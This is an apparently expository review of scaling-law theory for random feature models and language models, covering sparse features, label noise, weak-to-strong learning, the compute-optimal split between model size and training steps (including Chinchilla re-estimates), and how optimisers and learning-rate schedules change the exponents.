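### When some features rarely appear

Equal exponents for data and model size are a strong prediction, and the evidence from language models is mixed. Maloney and colleagues note that the first large study found different exponents, while a later one that trained its models for longer found equal ones. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) showed that a random feature model can have different exponents if some of its base features are usually zero.

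In this model, the k-th base feature is nonzero with probability k^(−r), independently of the others. Its nonzero values are scaled with k so that the feature's overall variance is proportional to k^(−a). The target weights all have the same typical size. The covariance is then the same as for ordinary Gaussian features with a = b.

If data are plentiful, every important feature has appeared many times and only the covariance matters, so the loss is proportional to N^(−(a−1)) as before. If data are scarce, many features never appear and the model can't learn their weights, as in the earlier example of switching features. Feature k appears about Pk^(−r) times in P examples. When r is above 1, the cutoff is therefore at k* ≈ P^(1/r), and the loss is proportional to

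P^(−(a−1)/r).

When r is below 1, the features appear often enough for the usual law to hold.

Sous and Winer simulated the case r = 2 and a = 3.3, in which the exponent is 2.3 for model size but only 1.15 for data. Ten thousand examples reveal only about 177 features, so the double-descent peak occurs at a model size of about 177 instead of 10,000.

The asymmetry was weaker with a random ReLU layer. The exponent for model size was about 1.5. The exponent for data was also about 1.5 when the features were dense, but about 1.2 when they were sparse. The mechanism is plausible for real data, where some words and medical conditions are rare, but these experiments all used synthetic inputs. Sous and Winer leave tests on deeper networks and transformers to future work.

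### Label noise and a ridge penalty

The bottleneck laws assume labels without noise. With noise of variance σ², every direction that the model learns adds an error of about σ²/P. The loss is then roughly

k*^(−(a−1)) + σ²k*/P,

so learning too many directions does harm. The best cutoff is proportional to P^(1/a), and the loss there to P^(−(a−1)/a). For a = 1.5, noise reduces the exponent for data from 1/2 to 1/3. The model also needs fewer features. On a hard task, N proportional to P^(1/a) is enough, which for a million examples means on the order of 10,000.

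A ridge penalty can set the cutoff. Defilippis and colleagues proved a formula for the test loss that holds at finite N and P, with no need to send either to infinity or to fix their ratio. If S is the sum of the learned fractions λ_k/(λ_k + δ), their equation for δ simplifies to

(1 − S/N)(1 − S/P) = ρ/δ,

where ρ is the ridge penalty for a training loss averaged over examples. As ρ goes to zero, S approaches the smaller of N and P, as in the bottleneck laws. A larger ρ lowers S, so the model learns fewer directions.

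A second formula converts δ into the test loss. For typical spectra and penalties that are not too small, the predicted loss has, with high probability, a relative error of order 1/√N + 1/√P, up to logarithmic factors. Because the error is relative, the formula stays accurate even when the loss is tiny, as a scaling law requires. The number of base features can be infinite.

The proof assumes that certain averages over the eigenfunctions fluctuate very little. Defilippis and colleagues call this assumption restrictive and say that many nonlinear features violate it, but they found that the formula also works on real data. From the formula they derived the exponent (a − 1)/a, which holds if a − 1 is at most 2b. According to classical results for kernel methods, no method can guarantee a better exponent for all targets of this kind.

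### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Developers often train one model, the student, on labels produced by another, the teacher. In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and the student did better than its teacher. They called this weak-to-strong generalization. In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a student can have a better scaling exponent than its teacher, or only a loss that is lower by a constant factor.

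Wu and colleagues studied a teacher that is a random feature model trained with a ridge penalty on P noisy examples. The student has its own random features and penalty, and trains only on fresh inputs labeled with the teacher's predictions. They found that the student can have a better exponent than the teacher, but only if the teacher's settings were poor.

The cutoff explains the main case. Suppose a = 1.5 and the teacher's penalty is so small that it learns P^0.9 directions. The teacher's error from label noise is then proportional to P^(−0.1), so it hardly falls with more data. A student with a larger penalty can learn only the first P^(2/3) directions from the teacher's labels and leave out the noise in the others. Its loss is then proportional to P^(−1/3), the best exponent possible. The student needs at least about one example for each direction the teacher learned, but no true labels.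 It can reach the best exponent even when the teacher's loss doesn't fall with P at all.

A teacher with the best penalty and enough features already has this exponent, so no student can improve the exponent further. In the noisy case, the student outperforms its teacher because it is more strongly regularized, which is nearly the opposite of what the term "weak-to-strong" suggests.

In a second case, the student does need more features than the teacher, and the exponent can improve even without noise in the teacher's labels. This case requires an easy task and a teacher with too few features. On easy tasks, much of a narrow model's error comes from the random draw of its features. A wider student with a suitable penalty can remove part of that error, much as it removes label noise.

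Simulations with 20,000 base features closely matched the predicted exponents. The proof is less complete than the one for a single model because its error bound is absolute rather than relative. It guarantees the predicted student loss only where that loss falls slowly enough to stay above the bound, which includes some cases where the student has a better exponent than the teacher.

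## How should a fixed compute budget be split between model size and training steps?

With a fixed batch size, training N weights for t steps takes compute C proportional to N times t, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train for fewer steps. Paquette and colleagues give an example with a budget of 10 million operations and one training example per step. A random feature model with 1,600 weights can train for 6,250 steps, but it is too small to benefit much from that many. A model with 51,200 weights gets fewer than 200 steps and has learned little when the budget runs out. The lowest loss comes from about 6,400 weights and 1,600 steps.

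### Balancing time against size

Suppose there is plenty of data, so that only time and model size limit the loss. On a hard task, the bottleneck laws suggest a loss of about

p t^(−s) + q N^(−(a−1)),

where p and q are constants. At fixed C, a larger N lowers the second term but leaves fewer steps, which raises the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives s p t^(−s) = (a−1) q N^(−(a−1)). Since s = (a−1)/b, the time term is b times the size term at the optimum, whatever the constants are. Keeping this ratio as the budget grows requires t proportional to N^b, and therefore

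N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)), t ∝ C^(b/(1+b)), loss ∝ C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)).

Bordelon and colleagues derived this rule. Doubling the number of features lets the model learn about twice as many directions, but the slowest of these takes 2^b times as long to learn as the slowest one before. Since b is above 1, training time has to grow faster than model size, and the difference is larger when the eigenvalues fall faster.

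For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the best way to use a hundredfold increase in compute is to train for about 13 times as many steps with about 8 times as many features, which cuts the loss to about 36% of its earlier value. If the original split was optimal, putting all the extra compute into steps would cut the loss only to 53%, and putting it all into features would cut it only to 60%.

At the best split, training stops before the model is fully trained. In this example, 56% of the model's loss comes from stopping early and 44% from its limited size. The loss changes little near the best split. Doubling the model size and halving the steps raises it by only about 5%, although using ten times the model size and a tenth of the steps raises it by 54%. The best split is therefore hard to measure precisely, but small errors in choosing it add little loss.

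The rule describes networks in the lazy regime well. For the image task described earlier, it predicts a loss proportional to C^(−0.05), so halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. Bordelon and colleagues found excellent agreement between this prediction and linearised networks of different widths, but networks that learned features improved considerably faster.

If training time grows as N^b, both terms of the loss shrink by the same factor as the model grows, so the loss curves of all model sizes coincide after rescaling. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) explains why this happens under compute-optimal training. Minimising the loss balances the derivatives of two power laws, and making the curves coincide requires balancing the power laws themselves. These two conditions differ only by a constant factor. When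 training time grew with model size at the wrong rate, the loss scaled worse and the curves no longer coincided.

### The Chinchilla study and its re-estimates

Language-model developers faced the same choice before this theory existed. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that model size and the number of tokens should instead grow at the same rate. They based this on more than 400 language models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. With a fixed batch size, tokens are proportional to steps, so equal growth corresponds to b = 1 in the rule above.

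One of the three methods in the Chinchilla paper fitted the loss with a constant plus separate power laws for model size and tokens, much like the two-term balance. The fit implied that the best model size grows as C^0.454, which corresponds to b ≈ 1.2. Bordelon and colleagues cited the small asymmetry in the Chinchilla results as consistent with their theory.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that this estimate came from a faulty fit. They recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, repeated the fit, and found an exponent for model size of 0.513, with a standard error of 0.018. The original optimiser had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. The early stop also explained the original fit's suspiciously narrow confidence interval, which would have required about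 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter instead of about 70, in line with the other two methods. The new exponent corresponds to b ≈ 0.95 and is compatible with b = 1, so this estimate now provides little evidence for an asymmetric split.

The 20-token rule has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found three possible readings of the study's parameter counts, which differed by up to 15.2%, but the choice hardly affected the results. Adding a constant to every count can do more harm, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones and so changes the slope of the fitted trend. Errors in counting also help to explain the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) credit Pearce and Song with tracing the disagreement to how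 the two studies counted parameters, and Porian and colleagues with tracing it to last-layer compute, learning-rate warm-up and optimiser tuning.

Videau and colleagues question the Chinchilla law's use of separate terms for model size and data, which implies that the benefit of a larger model does not depend on how much data it sees. In 404 published training runs, larger models gained more from additional data than smaller ones. The researchers capture this interaction by raising the sum of the two power laws to a fitted exponent k, where k = 1 gives the Chinchilla law. They found k between 0.31 and 0.45 on these runs and on 134 of their own. The new law reduced prediction errors in most tests by a factor of 1.5 to 3 or more. On the original Chinchilla data, k was much closer to 1 and the new law did about as well as the old one.

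Raising the sum to a power does not move its minimum, so the formula for the best split stays the same. But the fitted exponents inside the sum change, which changes the recommended split. On the published runs, the best number of tokens per parameter falls as compute grows, roughly as C^(−0.14) when estimated directly from the slopes of the loss. On Videau and colleagues' own runs, the fitted exponents imply that it rises. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. The best ratio may therefore depend on the dataset.

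*How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also shows how much the form of the fitted law matters. It fits a law with separate terms for model size, training steps and batch size. When this law is reduced to a Chinchilla-type law, it agrees with a direct fit on the best model size only over a fairly small range of compute. The paper advises against relying on the three-term law to choose model size.

### Loss with SGD noise

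Adding one term for time and one for size is not always right for a random feature model either. Paquette and colleagues analysed its training with one-pass SGD, for power-law eigenvalues and targets. Each update uses only a few fresh examples, so it differs from the true gradient by a random amount whose variance is proportional to the current loss. On average over the examples, the loss is

L(t) = F(t) + Σ_{t'<t} G(t − 1 − t') L(t').

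F(t) is essentially the loss under gradient descent with unlimited data. G(τ) is how much of the extra loss from one unit of noise remains after τ steps. The equation is the Volterra equation mentioned earlier. The loss appears on both sides because a higher loss makes the updates noisier, which raises later losses.

For a batch of one example and a small learning rate η,

G(τ) ≈ η² Σ_j κ_j² e^(−2ηκ_jτ),

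where the κ_j are the eigenvalues of the finite model's kernel. Later training therefore removes noise quickly along directions with large eigenvalues and slowly along the others. Added up over all τ, G comes to about half of η Σ_j κ_j. This total must stay below 1, or each unit of noise would cause more than one further unit and the loss would grow without limit.

The accumulated noise has two parts. Noise from recent steps is proportional to the recent loss, so it only multiplies F(t) by a constant. Noise from the first steps is much larger, because the model had learned almost nothing then, and the part that remains at time t adds a separate term proportional to G(t). Paquette and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, the loss is F(t) plus this term. F(t) is itself a sum of three terms, so the loss has four. For b above 1, they scale as follows.

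| Term | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned features | t^(−s) | Directions of the target that the model has not yet had time to learn |
| Limiting loss | N^(−(a−1)) on hard tasks, N^(−b) on easy ones | The part of the target that a model of this size can never learn |
| Distorted features | N^(−1) t^(−(1−1/b)), on easy tasks only | Parts of the leading base features that the random projection moves into slow directions |
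| SGD noise | t^(−(2−1/b)) | Random errors from early updates that training has not yet removed |

The two-term balance includes only the aligned features and the limiting loss. One of the two terms it omits is distortion, which arises because the finite model's directions do not match the base features exactly. A small part of each leading base feature is spread over many directions with small eigenvalues, where the model learns it slowly. This adds an error of about κ/N to a direction with eigenvalue κ, and summing these errors over the directions still unlearned at time t gives the third term. On hard tasks, the target already has so much power in the slow directions that distortion never dominates.

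The distortion term also links model size and training time, but it can't explain the interaction that Videau and colleagues measured because it has the opposite effect. The term is already small in a large model, so such a model gains less from reducing it through longer training. The other terms are known only up to constant factors, so they don't settle whether the theory can explain the result.

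### Four phases

Which terms matter depends on a and b. Paquette and colleagues divide the possible values into four phases, then split Phase I into three parts and Phase IV into two, giving seven regions. In each region, the best split makes two of the four terms about equal. The table shows the regions with simple formulas.

| Phase | Exponents | Terms in balance | Best model size N | Lowest loss |
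|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | b > 1, a < b + 1 | Aligned features, limiting loss | C^(1/(1+b)) | C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)) |
| Ib | b < 1, 1 < a < b + 1 | Aligned features, limiting loss | C^(1/2) | C^(−(a−1)/2) |
| II | b > 1, b + 1 < a < 2b | Aligned features, distorted features | C^(1−b/a) | C^(−(a−1)/a) |
| III | b > 1, a > 2b | SGD noise, distorted features | C^(1/2) | C^(−(1−1/(2b))) |
| IVa | b from 0.59 to 1, a > b + 1 | SGD noise, limiting loss | C^(1/2) | C^(−b/2) |

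Phase Ia contains the hard tasks with b above 1, including the two examples worked out earlier, and Phases II and III contain the easy ones. In Phases II and III, the best training run ends as soon as distortion starts to dominate the loss. Beyond that point, the loss falls as N^(−1) with model size but only as t^(−(1−1/b)) with training steps. Training the model further would still lower its loss, but a larger model trained for fewer steps would reach a lower loss with the same compute.

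In Phase III, the loss exponent no longer depends on a. Making the target easier lowers the aligned-features term, but SGD noise is already larger. Since the noise comes from the training algorithm, a different optimiser could change the exponent.

When b is below 1, the sum of the eigenvalues grows with the number of base features M, so Paquette and colleagues have to keep M proportional to N. The learning rate then has to shrink as N^(b−1) to control the noise. For easy tasks with b below about 0.59 (Phases Ic and IVb), the formulas are more complicated and the best model size grows faster than C^(1/2). In Phase IVb, the noise takes so long to remove that a larger model is a better use of compute than more training steps. The Phase Ic result rests on an assumption, because the proof covers only b above 1/2. If a is below 1, the loss does not follow a power law, because even very large models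 miss a fixed share of the target.

Paquette and colleagues conclude that the two-term balance gives the right exponents only in Phase Ia. In Phases Ib and Ic, the same two terms balance, but the shrinking learning rate changes the exponents. In Phases II to IV, the balance leaves out a term that matters. Bordelon and colleagues could leave out SGD noise because they assumed a small learning rate or large batches, but this assumption doesn't remove the distortion, which comes from the random projection and is present even in gradient flow. Their DMFT equations include the distortion, so the error comes from the shortcut used to derive a compute-optimal rule from those equations. The error doesn't affect hard tasks with b above 1, which Bordelon and colleagues consider typical of real data.

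### Why size often grows as the square root of compute

In Phases Ib, III and IVa, which cover a large part of the diagram, the best model size is proportional to C^(1/2) regardless of the values of a and b, so model size and training steps grow at the same rate, as in the Chinchilla study.

In Phase III, noise and distortion affect the same slow directions. Along a direction with eigenvalue κ, distortion adds an error of about κ/N and noise adds about κ². At time t, the model is learning directions with κ of about 1/t, so these errors are about 1/(tN) and 1/t², which are equal when t is about N. The target and the spectrum change the total size of the errors, but not the time at which they are equal.

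In Phases Ib and IVa, the square root comes from the learning rate. The slowest direction that a model of size N can learn has an eigenvalue of about N^(−b), so learning it takes about N^b units of continuous time. The learning rate has to shrink as N grows, so each step covers only about N^(b−1) units. Learning this direction therefore takes about N^b / N^(b−1) = N steps.

Paquette and colleagues suggest that there may be a universal scaling law behind these results, and say that the result "verifies theoretically the Chinchilla scaling". That seems too strong. In the model, equal scaling can arise for many different spectra and targets, which might explain why language models trained on different data have similar exponents. But it also arises from the simple two-term balance whenever b is close to 1, so we can't tell from an exponent of 0.5 which mechanism, if either, is at work in a language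 model.

Measured exponents above 0.5 are harder to explain. If b is above 1, the best size in the random feature model never grows faster than C^(1/2). But Videau and colleagues estimated from the published runs that the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as C^(−0.14), which means that size grows as about C^0.57. The random feature model can produce such an exponent only on easy tasks with b below 0.59. The comparison is loose, because language models use a different loss function and those runs used batch sizes that varied with the token budget.

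### Measured exponents keep drifting

Paquette and colleagues tested their predictions by simulating models and applying two of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods to the loss curves. For b = 1.4 and a = 2.8, on the boundary between Phases II and III, the lowest loss fell as C^(−0.648), close to the predicted C^(−0.643). The best model size grew as C^0.508 or C^0.525, depending on the method, against a predicted C^0.5. The two-term rule instead gives exponents of −0.75 for the loss and 0.42 for the size. Even with the correct limiting loss for easy tasks, it gives −0.67 and 0.48, so the missing terms make a measurable difference.

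They repeated the test for 32 pairs of exponents. The loss exponents agreed with the theory quite well, and the size exponents somewhat less well, as expected from such a flat minimum. The results also depended on the range of budgets used in the fit. With b = 1 and a = 2.4, narrowing that range moved the fitted size exponent from 0.51 to 0.58, while the theory predicts 0.5.

SGD noise causes part of this variation, but part remains without it. Paquette and colleagues solved the Volterra equation numerically for many closely spaced model sizes, which gives smooth loss curves. They then measured the exponents over a short range of budgets and moved that range upwards. As the budget grew from about 20,000 to 20 million operations, the loss exponent fell from 0.440 to 0.413 and the size exponent rose from 0.450 to 0.575. A single fit over the whole range gave 0.42 and 0.52, which does not show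 the drift.

The exponents drift because several power laws add up, and the smaller ones fade slowly. If two terms have time exponents that differ by 0.1, training must run 10 billion times longer to change their ratio by a factor of 10. Near the boundary between two phases, competing terms have nearly equal exponents, so the drift can continue over a very wide range of compute. Paquette and colleagues consider a thousand weights enough to measure the loss exponent to within about 0.05. But the exponents were still changing at the largest sizes they could reach in a day on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. In Phase IV, they could not train models large enough for the measured exponents to match the theory.

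They see this as a warning about scaling laws fitted to real networks. A power law can fit every available run closely and still have the wrong exponent for a much larger one. The standard error of 0.018 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for the Chinchilla exponent comes from refitting random resamples of the same runs, so it would not reveal this kind of drift in the exponent.

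## Can a different optimiser or learning-rate schedule change the exponent?

In a random feature model, a better optimiser can change how fast the loss falls with training time, and therefore with compute. The loss of a fully trained model depends on how much of the target the features can represent, so a better optimiser cannot change how that loss falls with model size.

Many improvements affect only the constant in front of a power law. Suppose the loss falls as C^(−0.05), and a new optimiser with the same exponent needs half the compute to reach a given loss. It will still need half the compute when the budget is a thousand times larger, because only the constant has improved. If the new optimiser instead raises the exponent to 0.055, the ratio of the old optimiser's compute to the new one's at equal loss grows by about 26% with every tenfold increase in the new one's compute. A saving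 that grows with scale therefore points to a better exponent.

### Momentum with a growing memory

Momentum methods add past gradients to each update. Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, analysed them for the randomly projected model, with one-pass training, small batches and no label noise. If g_t is the gradient on the batch at step t, the updates are

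m_t = (1 − Δ(t)) m_(t−1) + g_t,

w_(t+1) = w_t − η g_t − γ(t) m_t.

Ordinary momentum keeps Δ and γ fixed. With Δ = 0.1, m_t is roughly the sum of the last ten gradients. Apart from noise, the gradient hardly changes over ten small steps, so this is much like SGD with a learning rate of η + 10γ. Ferbach and colleagues proved that this kind of momentum has the same exponents as SGD.

Their own method, dimension-adapted Nesterov acceleration (DANA), sets Δ(t) = δ/(1 + t) for some constant δ, so that m_t covers a fixed share of the steps taken so far. Along a direction that the model learns slowly, successive gradients point the same way, so the sum m_t grows in proportion to t and the weights speed up. With a constant γ, they would travel about as far in t steps as SGD does in γt² steps.

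But m_t also accumulates noise, and training eventually diverges if γ is constant. To prevent this, γ must be no larger than about one divided by the number of directions in use. DANA-constant sets this number to its maximum, N. DANA-decaying uses the number of directions that SGD would have learned by step t, which is about t^(1/b), so its γ shrinks as t^(−1/b).

The loss still has the four terms described earlier (aligned features, limiting loss, distorted features and SGD noise), but an effective time replaces t. The table leaves out constant factors.

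| Method | γ | Effective time | Steps to reach the limiting loss | The same for b = 2, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, with or without ordinary momentum | Zero or constant | t | N^b | 1,000,000 |
| DANA-constant | 1/N | t²/N, once t exceeds N | N^((b+1)/2) | 32,000 |
| DANA-decaying | t^(−1/b) | t^(2−1/b) | N^(b²/(2b−1)) | 10,000 |

On hard tasks with b above 1, DANA-decaying raises the time exponent from s to (2 − 1/b)s. For a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the exponent rises from 0.40 to 0.48. There is little room for further gain in this example, because the number of examples is proportional to t and even full training on noiseless data has an exponent of only 0.5. SGD does worse than this because it discards each example before the model has learned the slow directions from it, and DANA-decaying's longer memory recovers much of the difference.

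For the image task described earlier, where b is about 2 and a is about 1.15, the exponent for compute would rise from 0.050 to 0.064. Halving the lazy model's loss would then take about 50,000 times more compute, instead of a million times. The best split of the compute budget also changes. For b above 1, the best model size under DANA-decaying never grows as C^(1/2), so the square-root rule that Paquette and colleagues found in Phase III depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

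Ferbach and colleagues checked their theory on 84 pairs of exponents, with models of up to 12,800 features. The measured loss exponents were within 0.09 of the predictions, and the size exponents within about 0.13. When b is below 1, DANA does no better than SGD, and it is not known whether any method can do better.

Schedule-Free SGD and Adam did not improve the exponent in the same tests. Schedule-Free SGD, which averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate, corresponds to γ proportional to 1/t. Its effective time is then proportional to t, so the theory predicts no gain. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, appeared to scale like SGD, but it was tested on only one task, with b = 2.4 and a = 3.8, and on models of 250 to 2,000 features.

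Other ways of lengthening the memory also work. *SGD with memory* (2024) found that ordinary momentum with constant settings cannot speed up SGD on power-law spectra in this sense, but that a slight generalisation can. *Corner Gradient Descent* (2025) showed that an algorithm with unlimited memory can nearly double the time exponent in some cases. An approximation that stores only five extra vectors achieved nearly the predicted speed-up on synthetic data and handwritten digits.

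### When signSGD helps

Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. Theorists often replace it with signSGD, which moves every weight by the same amount η, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, worked out how signSGD changes each term of the loss.

SignSGD's steps do not shrink with the gradients as the loss falls. This speeds up learning and raises the exponent of the aligned-features term from s to 2s/(2 − s), for instance from 0.4 to 0.5. SGD's noise shrinks along with the loss, but with a constant learning rate and b above 1, signSGD's noise stays at about η²N however long training continues. Larger models therefore need a smaller η.

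On hard tasks with b above 1, these two effects cancel exactly. Lowering the noise to the level of the limiting loss requires η proportional to N^(−a/2). With this learning rate, the model takes about N^b steps to reach the limiting loss, as with SGD. The exponent for compute is also unchanged in the rest of Phases I and II.

In most of Phases III and IV, where SGD noise limits training, signSGD has a better exponent than SGD because a suitable η can balance signSGD's noise against the other terms. For b = 1.5 and a = 3.75, the best loss falls as C^(−0.73) with signSGD and C^(−0.67) with SGD, and the best model size grows as C^0.6 with signSGD and C^0.5 with SGD.

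Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training gives signSGD a further advantage on very hard tasks with b above 1 and a below b + (b − 1)/(2b − 1). For the image task, which is one of these, Kim and colleagues' bound implies a compute exponent of at least 0.062, close to what DANA-decaying achieves. Lowering the learning rate in this way does not improve SGD's exponent in Phases I and II.

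Kim and colleagues conjecture that Adam follows the same law as signSGD if it averages squared gradients over a long enough period, and their measured exponents for Adam agree with this. If so, Adam's failure in the DANA tests is expected, because the task with b = 2.4 and a = 3.8 belongs to Phase II, where signSGD has no advantage over SGD. That result gives little evidence about Adam in the noisier phases.

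The benefit of sign descent depends on the data in other models too. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studied a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. Sign descent scaled better with vocabulary size than gradient descent when word frequencies fell as fast as in natural language (Zipf's law) or more slowly, but worse when they fell faster.

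### The best learning-rate schedule

Label noise makes the learning rate matter more, because the noise does not shrink as the model improves. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) added label noise to a random feature model and calculated the schedule that gives the lowest loss after t steps. Their model keeps the N features with the largest eigenvalues instead of projecting all the base features at random. This removes the distorted-features term, so their results for easy tasks might change with a random projection.

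With a constant learning rate η and batch size B, the loss above the noise level is about

(ηt)^(−s) + σ²η/B,

where σ² is the variance of the label noise plus the part of the target that the model leaves out. A high learning rate lowers the first term and raises the second. At the best compromise, the loss falls as t^(−s/(1+s)).

A schedule can do better because later training removes noise from earlier steps, by an amount that depends on the sum of the remaining learning rates. For a given total amount of learning, the best schedule makes every step contribute equally to the noise in the final loss. Early steps can be large because there is plenty of time to remove their noise, but late steps must be small. If u is the fraction of training completed, the best learning rate is proportional to (1 − u)^(2b−1).

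The best time to start decaying the learning rate depends on the task. When a is below b, the model learns so slowly that the ideal learning rate would exceed the largest stable one. The best schedule then keeps the learning rate at the largest stable value for most of training and decays it only near the end, much like the warmup-stable-decay schedules that many developers use for language models.

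| | a > b | a < b |
|---|---|---|
| Initial learning rate | Proportional to t^(−(1−b/a)) | The largest stable value |
| Decay | Throughout training | In a final fraction proportional to t^(−(b−a)/(2b−1)) |
| Loss with the best schedule | t^(−(a−1)/a) | t^(−(a−1)/b) |
| Loss with the best constant rate | t^(−(a−1)/(a−1+b)) | t^(−(a−1)/(a−1+b)) |

Bordelon and Mori call a task easy when a is above b and hard when a is below b. Tasks can also be classed as easy or hard by whether the target norm is finite or infinite, and that boundary is at a = b + 1. A task with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 is hard by the norm but easy by Bordelon and Mori's definition, so the schedule for easy tasks applies. Its learning rate should fall as (1 − u)^1.5 from the beginning, which improves the time exponent from 0.29 to 0.33. The image task is hard by both definitions, and its exponent improves only from 0.070 to 0.075.

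Li, Wang and colleagues independently derived the same schedules for a kernel model with unlimited features in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026). They note that Luo and colleagues had already searched numerically for the best schedule for language models and found a final decay close to (1 − u)^1.5, which corresponds to b = 1.25 in this theory.

Both papers also found that the schedule's exact shape seldom matters. Any schedule that approaches zero faster than (1 − u)^(b−1) achieves the best exponent, provided its overall scale is right. Linear decay is therefore fast enough if b is below 2, and cosine decay, which ends like (1 − u)², is fast enough if b is below 3. Li and colleagues simulated cosine decay with b = 5 and obtained the slower scaling they had predicted.

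These schedules require developers to fix the length of training in advance. Bordelon and Mori found that when the length isn't known, even the best power-law decay in t gives no better exponent than a constant learning rate. But averaging the weights over time can replace the final decay. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) proved that for linear regression, a suitable decay with weight averaging reaches the best rates possible for SGD without a fixed training length. In its experiments on language models with 150 and 300 million parameters, constant and 1/√t learning rates with averaging did about as well as a tuned cosine schedule, in runs up to 32 times the Chinchilla length.

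The gain from momentum also depends on label noise. When Bordelon and Mori optimised momentum and learning rate together, the exponent improved only for a below b. They found this numerically and have no formula for the new exponent. For a above b, SGD with the best schedule already reaches (a − 1)/a, the limit for noisy labels given earlier. The analysis of DANA assumes noiseless labels, for which the limit is higher, so DANA can improve on SGD in this range.

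A larger batch reduces noise in much the same way as a smaller learning rate. When a > b, gradually increasing the batch size allows the learning rate to stay at its maximum. The model then needs fewer steps, and the exponent measured in steps improves from (a − 1)/a to (a − 1)/b. It still needs the same number of examples, so this saves time on parallel hardware but doesn't save data.

In experiments with real networks, Bordelon and Mori saw signs of both kinds of schedule. For a residual network trained on small images with SGD and a decaying learning rate, the best initial rate hardly changed with the length of training, as expected when a is below b. For a language model with 125 million parameters, the best initial rate fell as training got longer, as expected when a is above b. The second comparison is looser because the language model used Adam, which the theory does not cover.

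### Natural gradient and early stopping

*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that the optimiser cannot change the exponent for model size. Ramani and Jain trained random ReLU feature models with N = 25 to 5,000 features. When the eigenvalues of the inputs fell as 1/k², the fitted loss was proportional to N^(−0.31) with natural gradient and N^(−0.12) with gradient descent. Natural gradient, a form of preconditioning, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the features' covariance matrix so that the model learns every direction at the same rate. Ramani and Jain conclude that the difference is "not merely a convergence-speed effect".

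But every run had at least ten times as many examples as features, so the least-squares problem has a single solution. Every optimiser that converges reaches it, and must therefore have the same test loss at each N and the same exponent. (With more features than examples, different optimisers could converge to different solutions.)

The difference must therefore come from stopping early. Ramani and Jain calculated the natural-gradient solution directly, apart from a tiny ridge penalty, but stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps at every model size. In their convergence check with 5,000 features, the loss of gradient descent was still about 86% higher than the loss of the exact solution. The two fitted exponents imply that the ratio between the losses grows by a factor of about 1.9 from 200 to 5,000 features, and an 86% gap at the largest size is enough to explain that growth.

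Gradient descent did not follow a clean power law in this experiment either. With a fixed number of steps, training time becomes the main limit on the loss as the model grows, and the curve flattens. The fitted exponent therefore depends on the number of steps and the range of model sizes. A straight line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss in this case, and only 25% for the most steeply falling eigenvalues. With many more steps, the exponent should rise from 0.12 to nearly 0.31.

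Ramani and Jain acknowledge in an appendix that part of the advantage comes from the limited number of steps. They argue that the direct solution is not the only thing that matters, because another preconditioned method took 2,000 ordinary steps and had an exponent of 0.308. This suggests that preconditioning gets a model close to the solution sooner, but not that it leads to a different one.

Reaching the solution sooner still helps because compute-optimal training stops before the model is fully trained. Preconditioning can improve the time exponent in some models. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that evens out the singular values of each matrix update, in a model that stores pairs of items with power-law frequencies. The loss fell roughly as t^(−2) under Muon, but more slowly than 1/t under gradient descent. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers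 in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) found in another memory model that one step of Muon recovers as many items as several steps of SGD, but the two behave similarly late in training.

*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a nonlinear model whose data contain no power laws. The loss under SGD falls as t^(−1/3), while no single exponent describes Adam's loss curves. But both optimisers have the same data exponent of 1/3 when the best learning rate is used for each amount of data.

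### Tests on language models

Ferbach and colleagues first tested DANA-decaying on LSTMs, an older type of language model, with γ proportional to t^(−κ). In the random feature model, training diverges for κ below 1/b, improves on SGD for κ between 1/b and 1, and matches SGD above that. The LSTMs likewise diverged for κ below 0.6 and did no better than SGD from κ = 1 upwards. The compute exponent was best at κ = 0.7, but only slightly better than SGD's. SGD is also a weak baseline, since language-model developers normally use Adam.

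Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline in the follow-up, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*. They built the growing memory into AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and called the result ADANA. ADANA also lengthens the memory for squared gradients and decreases weight decay as 1/t. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on web text, using 20 tokens per parameter. A tuned AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss as ADANA. Adding only the weight-decay schedule to AdamW gave a gain of about 10%.

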